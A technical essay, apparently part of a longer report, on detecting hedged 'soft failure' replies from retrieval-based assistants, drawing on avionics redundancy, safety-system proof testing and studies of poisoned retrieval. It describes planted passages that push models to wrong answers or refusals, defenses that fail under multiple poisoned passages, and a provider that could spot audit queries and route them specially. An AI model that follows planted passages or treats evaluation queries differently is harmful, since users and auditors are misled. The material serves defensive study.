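| Dataset | Soft failures according to the model | Soft failures according to the students |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general facts) | 94% | 96.5% |
| FiQA (financial advice) | 96% | 94.5% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 90% | 91.8% |

This second result is much weaker than it looks, because nearly every answer in the sample was a soft failure. A judge that gave that verdict every time would have matched the students on more than nine answers in ten. The model scored only eight of the 150 answers above the soft failure range. The study therefore provides very little evidence of how often the judge would rate a good answer as a failure.

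The correlations are better evidence, because a high correlation is usually harder to get when scores cluster in a narrow range. A few extreme answers could still account for much of the correlation. The students also applied the same rubric as the model, so their agreement shows that the model can follow the rubric, but not that real users would find the same answers useless.

False alarms matter far more in ordinary use, where soft failures may be rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are soft failures, and a judge catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the other 980. Then 49 of its 67 flags (73%) are false.

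The same study gives one hint about how the score behaves on ordinary answers. Before planting any text, the researchers discarded questions whose answers scored below 4, which removed between 5 and 33 of every 100, depending on the dataset, the retriever and the model. With Llama-2-7B on general factual questions, switching retrievers raised the number from 8 to 31. Some of these answers were surely poor, as the models were old and the retriever may have missed the evidence. But the human check did not cover them separately, so the judge may have scored some good answers too low.

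The choice of judge also matters. Four models scored replies from the same setup, again with planted text:

| Judge | Soft failures | Hard failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.8% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 0.7% |

All four judges found a large majority of soft failures, so the effect does not depend on the quirks of one judge. The highest figure came from GPT-4.1 mini, whose scores had guided the writing of the planted text, as one would expect if the text was partly tailored to that judge. An operator who switched from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1 could see the measured rate fall by ten percentage points even if the assistant had not changed.

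Pradeep and colleagues tested nugget recall more broadly by comparing a fully automatic version with one in which NIST assessors edited the list of facts and graded the answers themselves. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two methods rank all systems in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. With scores averaged over 36 questions, the two methods' rankings of 45 submissions had a τ of 0.89, which means that, ignoring ties, they agreed on which of two submissions was better about 94% of the time.

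For single questions, the average τ was only 0.49, which means agreement on about 75% of pairs. It rose to 0.66 when people edited the facts and the model only graded, so the automatic lists account for part of the disagreement. Pradeep and colleagues call their fully automatic method "inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers". The method is better suited to comparing systems, or following one system over time, than to deciding whether this mechanic got a useful reply.

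Model judges can be stricter or more lenient than human assessors. In the 2024 track, GPT-4o was stricter than the NIST assessors. It found full support for 27% of the facts on the edited lists, compared with 36% for the assessors, and used the "partial" label much more often. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the assessors on a different set of questions. It gave a higher vital recall to all 20 submissions that people had graded, and the assessors' top submission rose from 0.39 to 0.48. A correction designed for one judge could therefore make another judge's scores worse.

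None of these comparisons tested whether judges favor fluent or cautious wording, which would be the most damaging bias in a monitor for soft failures. Zhang and colleagues think that verification methods often accept a hedge as a valid, cautious answer, but they offer this to explain their results and did not test it separately. Tone should sway a judge less when it only has to decide whether a reply states 45 Nm than when it has to rate overall usefulness. An operator can test either kind of judge by adding or removing polite qualifications in replies that people have already graded, without changing the facts, and seeing whether the judge's scores change.

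## Would comparing independent answers reveal the failure?

Judging replies one at a time leaves the operator dependent on the judge. Another method, common in aircraft design, is to compute a value more than once with separate equipment and compare the results. This doesn't require knowing the correct value in advance, so it would suit an operator who can't look up every torque in the manual. But the comparison is only useful if the results are independent.

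### A command channel and a monitor channel

Each flight-control computer on an Airbus airliner contains two channels. The command channel reads the pilot's controls and the sensors, calculates how far a control surface should move, and sends the order. The monitor channel makes the same calculation but cannot move the surface. It has its own processor, and a separate team may write its software, so that one programming mistake is unlikely to affect both channels.

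The check has four steps:

1. Both channels calculate the angle of, say, the elevator, which raises or lowers the nose.
2. A comparator subtracts one result from the other.
3. If the difference stays above a threshold for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself.
4. Another computer takes over.

Suppose the threshold is 1 degree. Results of 4.0 and 4.3 degrees count as agreement, because small differences are expected when the channels read their sensors at slightly different moments. If the results are 4.0 and 9.0 degrees, the computer is disconnected. The comparison doesn't show which channel is wrong, so both have to be disconnected, which makes the pair fail-silent.

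### Voting among three channels

With three channels, the system can reject a faulty one and keep working. Suppose three altimeters read 1,950, 1,945 and −8 feet. A voter that takes the middle value uses 1,945 feet, so the false reading has almost no effect. An average would give about 1,296 feet, which is badly wrong.

Outvoting *f* faulty channels takes 2*f* + 1 channels in total. If each of three channels is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least two are wrong is:

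$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

For *p* = 10%, this is 2.8%. Once the voter has excluded one channel, comparing the remaining two can reveal another fault but not which one has it.

### Leaving out one satellite at a time

A satellite navigation receiver can check its own position by a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. The receiver uses each satellite's signal to measure a distance, then solves for its three coordinates and its clock error. Four satellites are just enough to solve for these four unknowns, so four distances normally produce a position even if one of them is false. With five satellites, a false distance usually doesn't fit the others, which shows that something is wrong. With six, the receiver can work out which satellite is at fault.

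Suppose the receiver uses six satellites and its measured distance to satellite 3 is 300 meters too long. The receiver leaves out each satellite in turn and calculates a position from the other five. Five of the subsets include satellite 3, and the distances in each of them are inconsistent. Only the subset without satellite 3 is consistent, so the receiver excludes that satellite. In a common variant, the receiver compares the position calculated from all six satellites with each of the six positions calculated from five, and raises an alarm if any difference is too large.

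Most of the subsets are bad and the one that differs is right, so the receiver does not go by majority. Basic versions also assume that at most one satellite is faulty. With two faulty, every subset of five would contain at least one false distance.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

A second instrument can reveal a failure only if something compares it with the first. On February 25, 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport with two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The left one's reading dropped suddenly from 1,950 feet to −8 feet, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2009). ATC Network's *Faulty Altimeter factor in Turkish Airlines crash* reported, based on the flight recorder, that the right one was giving accurate data.

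The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, took its height from the left altimeter. It entered a mode that normally engages below 27 feet and cut the engines to idle, according to FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut*. Meanwhile, the right-hand autopilot, which used the right altimeter, kept the aircraft on the path to the runway. The nose rose as the speed fell. Lacagnina (2010) reports in *Automation at Odds* that the stall warning came at 460 feet, too low for the crew to recover. The crash killed nine people and injured 120, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010).

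*Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a study for the Board, explains why the working altimeter did not help. On 737s of this generation from before 2005, the autothrottle did not compare the two altimeters, even when the right autopilot was flying. The autothrottle would have switched to the right altimeter if the left had marked its data as invalid, but the left did not.

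The crew knew that the left altimeter was malfunctioning. They had reason to think they were protected, because the pilots' manuals did not mention that the autothrottle always used that altimeter. For 70 seconds the idle thrust also looked right, since the aircraft had to descend and slow down. After that, the crew would have had to notice that the thrust was not increasing again.

The Dutch Safety Board and Dekker draw somewhat different lessons. The Board found that the crew should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because the aircraft was not yet ready to land. Dekker criticizes Boeing's later advice to watch the automation more closely, arguing that it would "leave a single-failure pathway in place". A comparator would have detected that the altimeters differed by almost 2,000 feet. With only two readings, it could not have identified the false one, but it could have disconnected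 the autothrottle and warned the crew.

Boeing and many airlines already knew about the altimeter problems but did not consider them a safety risk. Most crews who encountered the problems did not report them. The Dutch Safety Board thinks more reports might have led Boeing to reconsider sooner.

### Answering with and without retrieval

The workshop's version of a monitor channel would be a second answer that the model writes without any documents. If the model can name a film's setting from memory but gives a vague answer when it reads the retrieved passages, something in the passages is probably suppressing the answer.

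This check would help little with the mechanic's question. The model has probably never seen the workshop's manual, so it would give a vague reply with or without the wrong passages, and the comparator would find agreement. If the model had learned 40 Nm from an old edition, the comparator would flag the correct answer of 45 Nm.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, raise the same objection to two existing defenses, AstuteRAG and TrustRAG, which use the model's own knowledge to find bad passages. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, found evidence of another problem when they replaced the top-ranked passage with an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. With Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, AstuteRAG's accuracy on 100 news questions fell from 66% to 3%. The same model did the answering and the checking, so the monitor was not a separate channel,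 and the model could follow the planted instruction in either role.

### An answer from each passage

The equivalent of voting is to ask the model the question once for each passage and combine the answers. Suppose the retriever returns five passages and only one contains the torque table. The model outputs "45 Nm" once and "I cannot find this" four times, so a majority vote would return the refusal.

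Altimeters all measure the same height, but most retrieved passages don't contain the torque for this bolt. In web search results that Shen and colleagues collected for three sets of questions, only 19% to 31% of the passages contained the answer word for word. A sensible vote therefore has to ignore passages without an answer. If only one passage gives a torque, its value wins by one vote to none, whether it is the correct 45 Nm or 60 Nm for the wrong bolt.

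Combining answers can also lose detail. RobustRAG, an earlier defense, has the model answer from each passage separately and keeps the keywords that enough answers share. Shen and colleagues used it with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write biographies. With no attack, the biographies scored 61 out of 100, compared with 81 for ordinary retrieval.

The separate replies would be more useful for detecting soft failures. If the model gives a definite torque from one passage but none when it reads all five together, the system could raise an alarm. This would catch a polite reply that omits the torque whenever the model had received the torque table. It would also raise false alarms when a passage gave the torque for a neighboring bolt.

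### Leaving out one passage at a time

The satellite method can go further and find the passage that causes the hedging. Suppose the model reads these five passages and writes the courteous paragraph. The system then removes each passage in turn and asks again:

| Passage removed | Reply from the other four |
|---|---|
| 1. Torque table, which gives 45 Nm | Vague |
| 2. Effect of lubrication on torque | Vague |
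| 3. Order in which to tighten the bolts | Vague |
| 4. Forum post claiming that published torques for this bolt conflict | "45 Nm" |
| 5. Warning not to reuse the old bolt | Vague |

Removing the forum post restores the answer, so the post is the likely cause. As with the satellites, a majority vote would give the wrong result, because four of the five replies are vague. The system has to look for a document whose removal turns a vague reply into a definite one.

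Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran a similar test on planted false answers. With one planted passage per question, they examined the questions where the false answer appeared only after the planting. When they removed the passage, the false answer disappeared in 45 of 46 cases on HotpotQA and 60 of 62 on Natural Questions. They knew which passage to remove, whereas an operator would have to try all of them. Still, the results suggest that removing the right passage usually changes the answer. Whether this holds for hedging is untested.

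Removing a passage can change the answer without improving it. If passage 4 were a recall notice saying that 45 Nm breaks the bolt, the vague reply would be safer than the definite one. If the passages came from two editions of the manual, removing the old one would give "45 Nm" and removing the new one would give "40 Nm". The test would reveal the conflict, but someone would still have to check the dates.

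Two passages that each cause hedging would defeat the test, because removing either leaves the other in place. The system could remove passages in pairs, at the cost of 10 more calls to the model. For *k* passages, *r* of which cause the problem, it may have to try up to

$$\binom{k}{r}=\frac{k!}{r!\,(k-r)!}$$

combinations, which is 120 for three culprits among ten passages. If the retriever missed the torque table altogether, no removal will bring the answer back.

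### ReliabilityRAG: removing contradictions

Shen and colleagues designed their method for web search, where a planted page usually tries to promote a specific false answer. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system discards passages that produce "I don't know".
2. A smaller language model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
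3. The system finds the largest group of passages whose answers contain no contradiction. If several groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. The model writes the final answer from that group.

If three passages give 45 Nm and two give 60 Nm, the system keeps the three. If two passages give 45 Nm and two give 60 Nm, it keeps the pair that includes the highest-ranked passage.

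The method has a mathematical guarantee. Let *k* be the number of relevant passages and *m* the number of sound ones. The checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two sound passages with probability ε₁, and misses one between a sound and a bad passage with probability ε₂. If no more than a fifth of the passages are bad, and

$$\varepsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m},\qquad \varepsilon_2<\frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

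for some μ between 0 and ½ and some δ between 0 and 1, then the chance that the chosen group contains a bad passage shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. With a perfect checker, the method finds exactly the sound passages whenever fewer than half are bad.

These conditions are demanding for a small set of passages. With eight sound passages and μ = ¼, the checker must report false contradictions in no more than about 3% of sound pairs and miss no more than about 23% of real ones. The checker that Shen and colleagues used classifies about 91% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly, and 70% of deliberately difficult ones. Those tests sort pairs into three categories, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason for confidence that the checker meets these limits. The proof also applies only when *k* is large enough. In simulations of small sets, the method worked until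 about three of ten passages were bad.

In practice the method works well against planted instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 500 Natural Questions, with ten passages for each question:

| Model | Method | No attack | Top passage replaced | Tenth passage replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary retrieval | 56.2 | 40.0 | 13.6 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 60.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
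| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary retrieval | 58.4 | 37.4 | 9.6 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 60.2 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary retrieval | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

It is less clear how much of this protection comes from comparing answers. In another test, on news questions with Mistral-7B, Shen and colleagues reversed each of the checker's verdicts with probability one half, which made the verdicts random. With the tenth passage replaced, accuracy was still 51%, compared with 60% for the normal method and 12% for ordinary retrieval. Most of the benefit here must have come from other steps, such as discarding passages. The comparison mattered more when the top passage was replaced, with accuracy at 55% using random verdicts and 68% using real ones.

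Checking for contradictions can also miss hedged answers. "Torque values vary" does not contradict "45 Nm", so a passage that leads the model to give the vague answer can stay in the group. Shen and colleagues found a related weakness when they planted a passage instructing the model to name both the right and the wrong answer. When this passage ranked first, it passed the filter for 72.4% of the questions, compared with 61.4% when it gave only the wrong answer. The final answers did not become less accurate, because the model often chose the right one of the two. A passage containing instructions to refer every user to the manufacturer might do more harm.

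The first step could help by accident. If the model replies "I don't know" when given only the forum post, the system will discard the post. If the model replies that published values conflict, the system will probably keep the post.

### PRA-RAG: finding a typical subset

Tan and colleagues compare groups of passages without asking the model to answer from each. In the standard setup, the retriever returns eight passages, which form 56 groups of three. The system joins the vectors of the passages in each group into a single vector. It then looks for the group at the center of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the 56 vectors. A group containing an unusual passage should lie outside the ball. The system averages the vectors of the three passages in the chosen group, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and passes the result to the model.

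The method relies on most groups being free of bad passages. With one bad passage among eight, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are clean, so the guarantee no longer applies. The stated poisoning rate in the main experiments is 20%, but the number of bad passages is rounded down, so only one passage in eight was bad.

The guarantee limits how far planted text can move the averaged vector. If *R* is the radius of a ball that still covers a majority of the groups after the worst allowed change, the vector can move by no more than 2*R*, or 3*R* with the approximate search that the system uses. The bound doesn't show whether the answer is correct, and it is loose. The reported bounds for attacks on Mistral-7B average between 1.21 and 1.55 radians, or 69 to 89 degrees, and two vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero. Several of the bounds for Vicuna-7B, another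 open model, are over 100 degrees.

To show that the center is a clean group, Tan and colleagues also have to assume that clean groups cluster together and that groups with a bad passage lie apart. This assumption seems doubtful for hedging, because a cautious page about torque may closely resemble the manual's advice.

The measured results are better than the guarantee. These are the figures for Mistral-7B with one planted passage among eight (MS MARCO is a set of web search questions):

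| Questions | Ordinary retrieval: correct | Ordinary retrieval: planted answer | PRA-RAG: correct | PRA-RAG: planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26% | 46% | 62% | 1% |
| MS MARCO | 33% | 18% | 63% | 1% |
| HotpotQA | 17% | 48% | 37% | 3% |

On HotpotQA, 60% of the replies with PRA-RAG were neither the correct answer nor the planted one. The published figures don't show how many of these were other wrong answers, refusals or soft failures.

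One of the attacks resembles the workshop's problem because it plants a "blocker" document to make the model refuse. With Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time on each of the three sets. This is encouraging for a single bad passage, but accuracy on HotpotQA was only 33%, and the test measured refusals, not polite non-answers.

The comparison also takes time. On Natural Questions, a reply took about 6 seconds with eight passages and 68 seconds with sixteen. Checking a random sample of 200 groups cut the sixteen-passage time to 11 seconds.

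### When the channels fail together

All these designs assume that the channels rarely fail for the same reason. A common-cause failure breaks this assumption. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after the same number overflow shut down both of its guidance units, which ran the same software. The backup unit shut down a fraction of a second before the primary.

Suppose each of two channels misses 10% of failures. If the misses are independent, both channels miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Now suppose that a share β of each channel's misses comes from causes that affect both. With *p* for the miss rate of one channel, the chance that both miss is about:

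$$\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

For β = 30%, this gives 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.035, or about 3.5%. Adding a third channel barely helps if the shared causes affect it too:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two channels both miss | Three channels all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Language models could fail in the same way for many reasons. Developers train them on much of the same public text, and often train one model on another's output. If training has taught both the assistant and its judge to treat cautious advice as good service, the judge may approve the courteous paragraph for the same reason the assistant wrote it. The 30% in the calculation is only an illustration, since none of these studies measured how often models miss the same soft failures.

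The passages are another common cause, because a second model that reads the same bad text may make the same mistake. Dahal and Xiong tested three models on 100 HotpotQA questions with five planted passages each. The planted answer appeared in 96 replies from Llama-3-8B, 95 from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and all 100 from Mistral-7B. A majority vote among the three would have failed on at least 96 of the questions. These counts include any reply that contained the planted answer, even one that disputed it, so they somewhat overstate the harm.

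A monitor that works differently from the model should make fewer of the same mistakes. The program that searches for a number followed by "Nm" was not trained on web text, and polite wording does not affect its result. A keyword search of the whole manual could find a torque table that the assistant's vector search had missed. Neither is fully independent, since both would fail if the indexing software had dropped the page.

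### More bad passages and vaguer replies

Detection can fail when there are more bad passages. Dahal and Xiong tested monitors that check the retriever's scores for unusual patterns, such as one passage scoring far above the rest. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, two of these monitors caught 59 of the 60 replies that contained the planted answer, but with five planted passages they caught none of 96. The model read only five passages, so planted text could fill the whole context, leaving no passage that stood out from the others.

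Leaving out one passage would fail in the same situation. In all 96 cases, at least one planted passage was enough to produce the false answer by itself, so removing a different passage would not have corrected the answer.

Some defenses work even when most of the passages are bad. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) describes a filter that looks for groups of passages that closely resemble one another, as planted passages often do. With four bad passages for every good one, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. In a workshop, though, near-identical pages may be successive editions of the same manual, and a filter like this could discard the ones with the answer.

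A defense can also stop false answers without restoring the true ones. Dahal and Xiong compared replies to the same questions with and without TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and then asks the model to resolve conflicts. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 replies but added it to 20 others. People who read these 40 pairs confirmed 16 of the removals and 6 of the additions. In the other 14 additions, the reply mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected it. A language model classified 35 of the replies without TrustRAG as endorsing the false answer, and 11 of the replies with it.

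A drop from 35 to 11 does not by itself show that a defense works, because Dahal and Xiong caution that a defense can achieve this by abstaining or giving vague replies. The mechanic could then get a soft failure instead of "60 Nm".

Their results on ordinary questions, with nothing planted, give some reason for concern. Without a defense, the judge rated replies to 87 of 200 HotpotQA questions correct. With TrustRAG, it rated replies to only 20 of those 87 questions correct and 5 incorrect, and was uncertain about 62. Hedged replies could explain much of this uncertainty, but so could poor judging, since the judge agreed with human verdicts on correctness in only 50 of 98 cases.

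Tan and colleagues also measured TrustRAG's accuracy on Natural Questions with nothing planted. It was more accurate than ordinary retrieval with Mistral-7B (65% against 61%) but less accurate with Vicuna-7B (51% against 67%). The effect on accuracy seems to depend heavily on the model, and neither study counted how many of the lost correct answers had become vague.

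## How often must questions with known answers be asked?

Comparing answers helps little when every channel uses the same bad passages. For some questions, the operator can avoid this problem by looking up the answer first. If the manual gives 45 Nm for the bolt, the operator can ask the live assistant the mechanic's question and check the reply for that value. "I cannot find this", the courteous paragraph and "60 Nm" would all fail. But a test question covers only one bolt at one moment. Engineers who maintain shutdown valves and fire detectors face the same limits, and they have worked out how often to test and what the tests will miss.

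### Tests for equipment that seems healthy

In a built-in test, the equipment checks itself automatically. For example, a computer might write a pattern to its memory and read it back. Such tests can run constantly, but they find only the faults their designers anticipated.

A proof test is more thorough and less frequent. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems, defines it as a "periodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures" so that a repair can restore the system to as-new condition or close to it (quoted in Green and Bell, *Proof Testing*, 2017). To test a shutdown valve, a technician might simulate high pressure at the sensor and confirm that the valve closes.

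Closing the valve can stop production, so some plants also run partial-stroke tests, which move the valve partway and back. A partial stroke can show that the valve isn't jammed, but not that it would close completely. The test can also shut the plant down by accident, so some operators install the equipment but don't use it.

Airline maintenance planners schedule failure-finding tasks for hidden functions when no other kind of maintenance would work. The interval between tasks depends on the consequences of a failure. Some functions, such as an engine's fire warning, are important enough to test before every flight.

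| Test | Example in equipment | Closest equivalent for the workshop assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in test | A computer checks its own memory | An automatic check that the database and the model respond |
| Partial-stroke test | A valve moves partway and back | A search for the torque table, without a written answer |
| Proof test | Simulated high pressure closes a valve | The mechanic's question, asked through the normal interface |
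| Scheduled failure-finding | A crew tests the fire warning before takeoff | A set of test questions at the start of each working day |

### The switch at Buncefield

A test can also cause the failure it is meant to find. On the night of December 10, 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, was filling with gasoline. *Buncefield*, the official report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites in Britain, describes what went wrong.

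At 3:05 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck, and the level on the control room display stopped rising while the tank kept filling. The three alarms that staff normally relied on to control filling took their readings from the same gauge, so none could sound. An independent switch near the top of the tank should have shut the valves and sounded a final alarm, but it was not working. By 5:37 a.m. gasoline was spilling from the roof vents, and a cloud of vapor spread to about 360 meters across before exploding soon after 6 a.m. More than 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire burned for five days.

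The switch had a lever for testing it without overfilling the tank. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back into service. Lowering it disabled the switch, because that position was for testing the same model when it was used to detect low levels. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the company that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering, and did not fit it. After periodic tests, the lever remained either in the disabled position or free to fall into it, so the switch could pass a test and then not work once the technician left.

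There had been more warning about the gauge, which had stuck 14 times since August 31. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. They logged only some of these faults, and nobody established the cause. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level didn't match the filling data, the kind of comparison nobody made at Texas City.

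After the accident, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* recommended testing the whole chain, from a sensor in contact with the liquid to the valve that stops the flow. It also recommended tests before and after maintenance. Where a full test is impractical, partial tests should overlap so that no part of the system goes untested.

The advice about overlap applies to the workshop. Suppose one test checks that the torque table is in the top ten search results, and another gives the model the table and checks that it replies "45 Nm". If the table ranks sixth and the live assistant uses only the top five passages, both tests pass but the mechanic still doesn't get the torque value.

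### How long a failure stays hidden

Let λ be the rate at which a device fails and *T* the time between tests, which is the exposure time in the FAA's sense. Assume that failures occur at a constant rate, that each test finds any failure, and that repair is immediate. The probability that the device has failed by time *t* after a test is:

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}\approx\lambda t\quad\text{when }\lambda t\text{ is small}$$

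This probability rises in nearly a straight line, from 0 just after one test to about λ*T* just before the next. Its average over the interval is therefore about half the final value:

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt\approx\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

On average, a failure happens halfway between two tests and stays hidden until the second. If the failure rate λ is 0.001 per day and the tests are 10 days apart, the device is failed and undetected 0.001 × 10 / 2 = 0.5% of the time, or nearly two days a year.

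Doubling the interval between tests doubles the average probability of failure on demand. Green and Bell give the example of a safety function with 1.6 dangerous undetected failures per million hours. Its average probability is 0.007 with yearly tests and 0.014 with tests every two years, which moves the function down one level on the standard's four-level scale.

The approximation is too high when λ*T* is large. For an aircraft part that fails once every 2,000 hours on average and is tested every 500 hours, the approximation gives 12.5%, while the exact average is 11.5%.

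The formula can also be turned around to find the interval for a chosen target:

$$T\approx\frac{2\times\text{acceptable share of time}}{\lambda}$$

The Buncefield gauge stuck 14 times in 102 days. To limit the time it spent stuck and undetected to at most 1% of the total, operators would have had to check it about every three and a half hours. Even checks that frequent could have come too late, because the tank overflowed two and a half hours after the gauge last stuck. More frequent tests would have been a poor substitute for repairing or replacing such an unreliable gauge.

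Repairs also take time, so the formula in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* adds the average repair time to *T*/2. If the workshop needs five days to rebuild its index after a failed test, the 0.005 becomes 0.001 × (5 + 5) = 0.010. During the repair, which accounts for half of that figure, the operator knows about the failure and can tell the mechanics to use the printed manual.

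### Tests that find only some failures

Few tests find every failure. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists several reasons. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would destroy it. Other parts cannot be reached while the plant is running, or are dangerous for workers to test. Some kinds of failure have no direct test, and some test methods are inadequate.

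The share of failures that a test can find is its coverage, *c*. If a partial test takes place every *T*₁ days and a complete one every *T*₂ days, the average becomes:

$$c\,\frac{\lambda T_1}{2}+(1-c)\,\frac{\lambda T_2}{2}$$

Suppose λ is still 0.001 per day, but the tests every 10 days can find only 40% of failures, and a full review every 90 days finds the rest. The first term is 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002 and the second is 0.6 × 0.045 = 0.027, for a total of 0.029. That is almost six times the 0.005 for complete tests every 10 days, and nearly all of it comes from failures that the frequent tests cannot find.

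Running the same partial tests more often therefore achieves very little:

| Schedule | Share of time failed and undetected |
|---|---|
| Tests with 40% coverage every 10 days, full review every 90 | 0.029 |
| The same tests every day | 0.027 |
| Coverage raised to 80%, same schedule as in the first row | 0.013 |
| Full review every 30 days, otherwise as in the first row | 0.011 |

Without a full review, failures that the tests don't cover accumulate. Green and Bell calculate that if yearly tests cover half of a component's dangerous undetected failures, its average probability of failure after ten years is 5.5 times what it would be with complete tests.

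An operator who always asks the same questions has this problem. Suppose the manual covers 100 topics, each equally likely to fail, and a fixed set of 40 questions covers 40 of them. Asking that set every 10 days and one question on each of the other 60 topics every 90 days takes 420 questions over 90 days, and gives the 0.029 calculated above. If the operator spread those 420 questions evenly, each topic would get one about every 21 days, and the figure would fall to 0.011.

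Some failures, such as a lost connection to the database, affect every topic at once, and almost any question would reveal them. A few fixed questions each day would catch these quickly, while a rotating set would test for failures in single topics.

### How many questions find a fault?

If a fault affects a fraction *p* of topics, the probability that at least one of *n* randomly chosen questions finds it is:

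$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* questions land on unaffected topics. The results depend heavily on how widespread the fault is:

| Topics affected | 30 questions | 300 questions | 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

If a fault affects a fraction *p* of topics, a 95% chance of detecting it requires about 3/*p* random questions. An operator whose assistant answers 300 such questions correctly has good evidence against a fault affecting 1% of topics, but the same test would miss a fault affecting 0.1% of topics about three times in four.

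The formula assumes that every question on an affected topic fails every time. Real faults can be less consistent. In the first of the three bugs that Anthropic described in 2025, about 0.8% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong kind of server. A set of 300 independent requests would have had a 91% chance of including at least one of these. But the company says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a misrouted request could still get a correct answer. If only one misrouted request in ten had produced a visibly wrong answer, the set would have had a 21% chance of revealing the fault. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the chance under the same assumption would have been 99%.

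The routing was also "sticky", meaning later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. An operator who asked all 300 questions in one conversation might have tested a single healthy server 300 times. Each test question should therefore start a new conversation.

Another of the bugs could make the same prompt succeed on one request and fail on the next, so a failure may be real even if the test passes on a second try. Asking the same question several times makes such a fault easier to catch. The same formula applies, with *p* as the share of attempts that fail and *n* as the number of attempts.

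### Failures that random questions miss

Random sampling is very unlikely to find a fault that affects only one question. If a planted document changes the torque given for a single bolt, and that bolt is one of 10,000 topics, 300 random questions have a 3% chance of including it. The fault may also depend on the wording of the question. If the document turns up in searches for "how tight" but not for "tightening torque", a test question that used the manual's term, "tightening torque", would miss it.

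The operator should deliberately choose questions about the bolts for which a wrong or missing torque could cause an accident, and ask each question in several wordings. Random questions can cover the rest of the manual.

Attackers also undermine the calculation of test intervals, because a constant λ means that a failure is equally likely on any day, whatever the test schedule. Someone who can edit a wiki in the document collection could add a misleading page the day after each test and remove it the day before the next. With tests every 10 days, the page would be present for eight days out of ten, and every test would pass. The true share of time with an undetected failure would be 0.8, not 0.005. Tests at random times would each have an 80% chance of falling on a day when the page was present, but they could detect it only if they included the targeted question.

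Ordinary failures don't occur at a constant rate either. They tend to come with changes, such as a new model version or a rebuilt index, so a test after each change is more useful than the same test when nothing has changed. The fuel storage guidance likewise calls for tests before and after maintenance.

Test questions can also be handled differently from ordinary ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. If the provider recognized an auditor's unusual queries, it could send them to the model it claimed to be using. The workshop could have a similar problem without any dishonesty. If the assistant stores answers to repeated questions to save money, a daily test question could keep returning last week's correct "45 Nm" after the torque table had disappeared from the index.

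### Drawing tests from real questions

Taking test questions from the mechanics' own messages reduces several of these problems. Real questions contain abbreviations, spelling mistakes and half-remembered part names that an engineer writing tests would probably leave out. They are also harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic. Using them changes *p* to a share of the questions mechanics actually ask, so a fault in a popular topic is more likely to appear in the sample than one in an obscure topic.

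The drawback is that somebody has to find each answer. Once a person has looked up the torque for a real question, the simplest check is to grade the reply the mechanic already received. The question was not a test when the mechanic asked it, so no system could have handled it as one. The operator can then add the question and the correct answer to the test set.

Real traffic underrepresents rare but dangerous topics, so it can't replace the deliberately chosen questions about safety-critical bolts. Privacy rules may also limit access to it. Anthropic says its privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the conversations they needed to find the 2025 bugs.

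### Known-answer checks on deployed models

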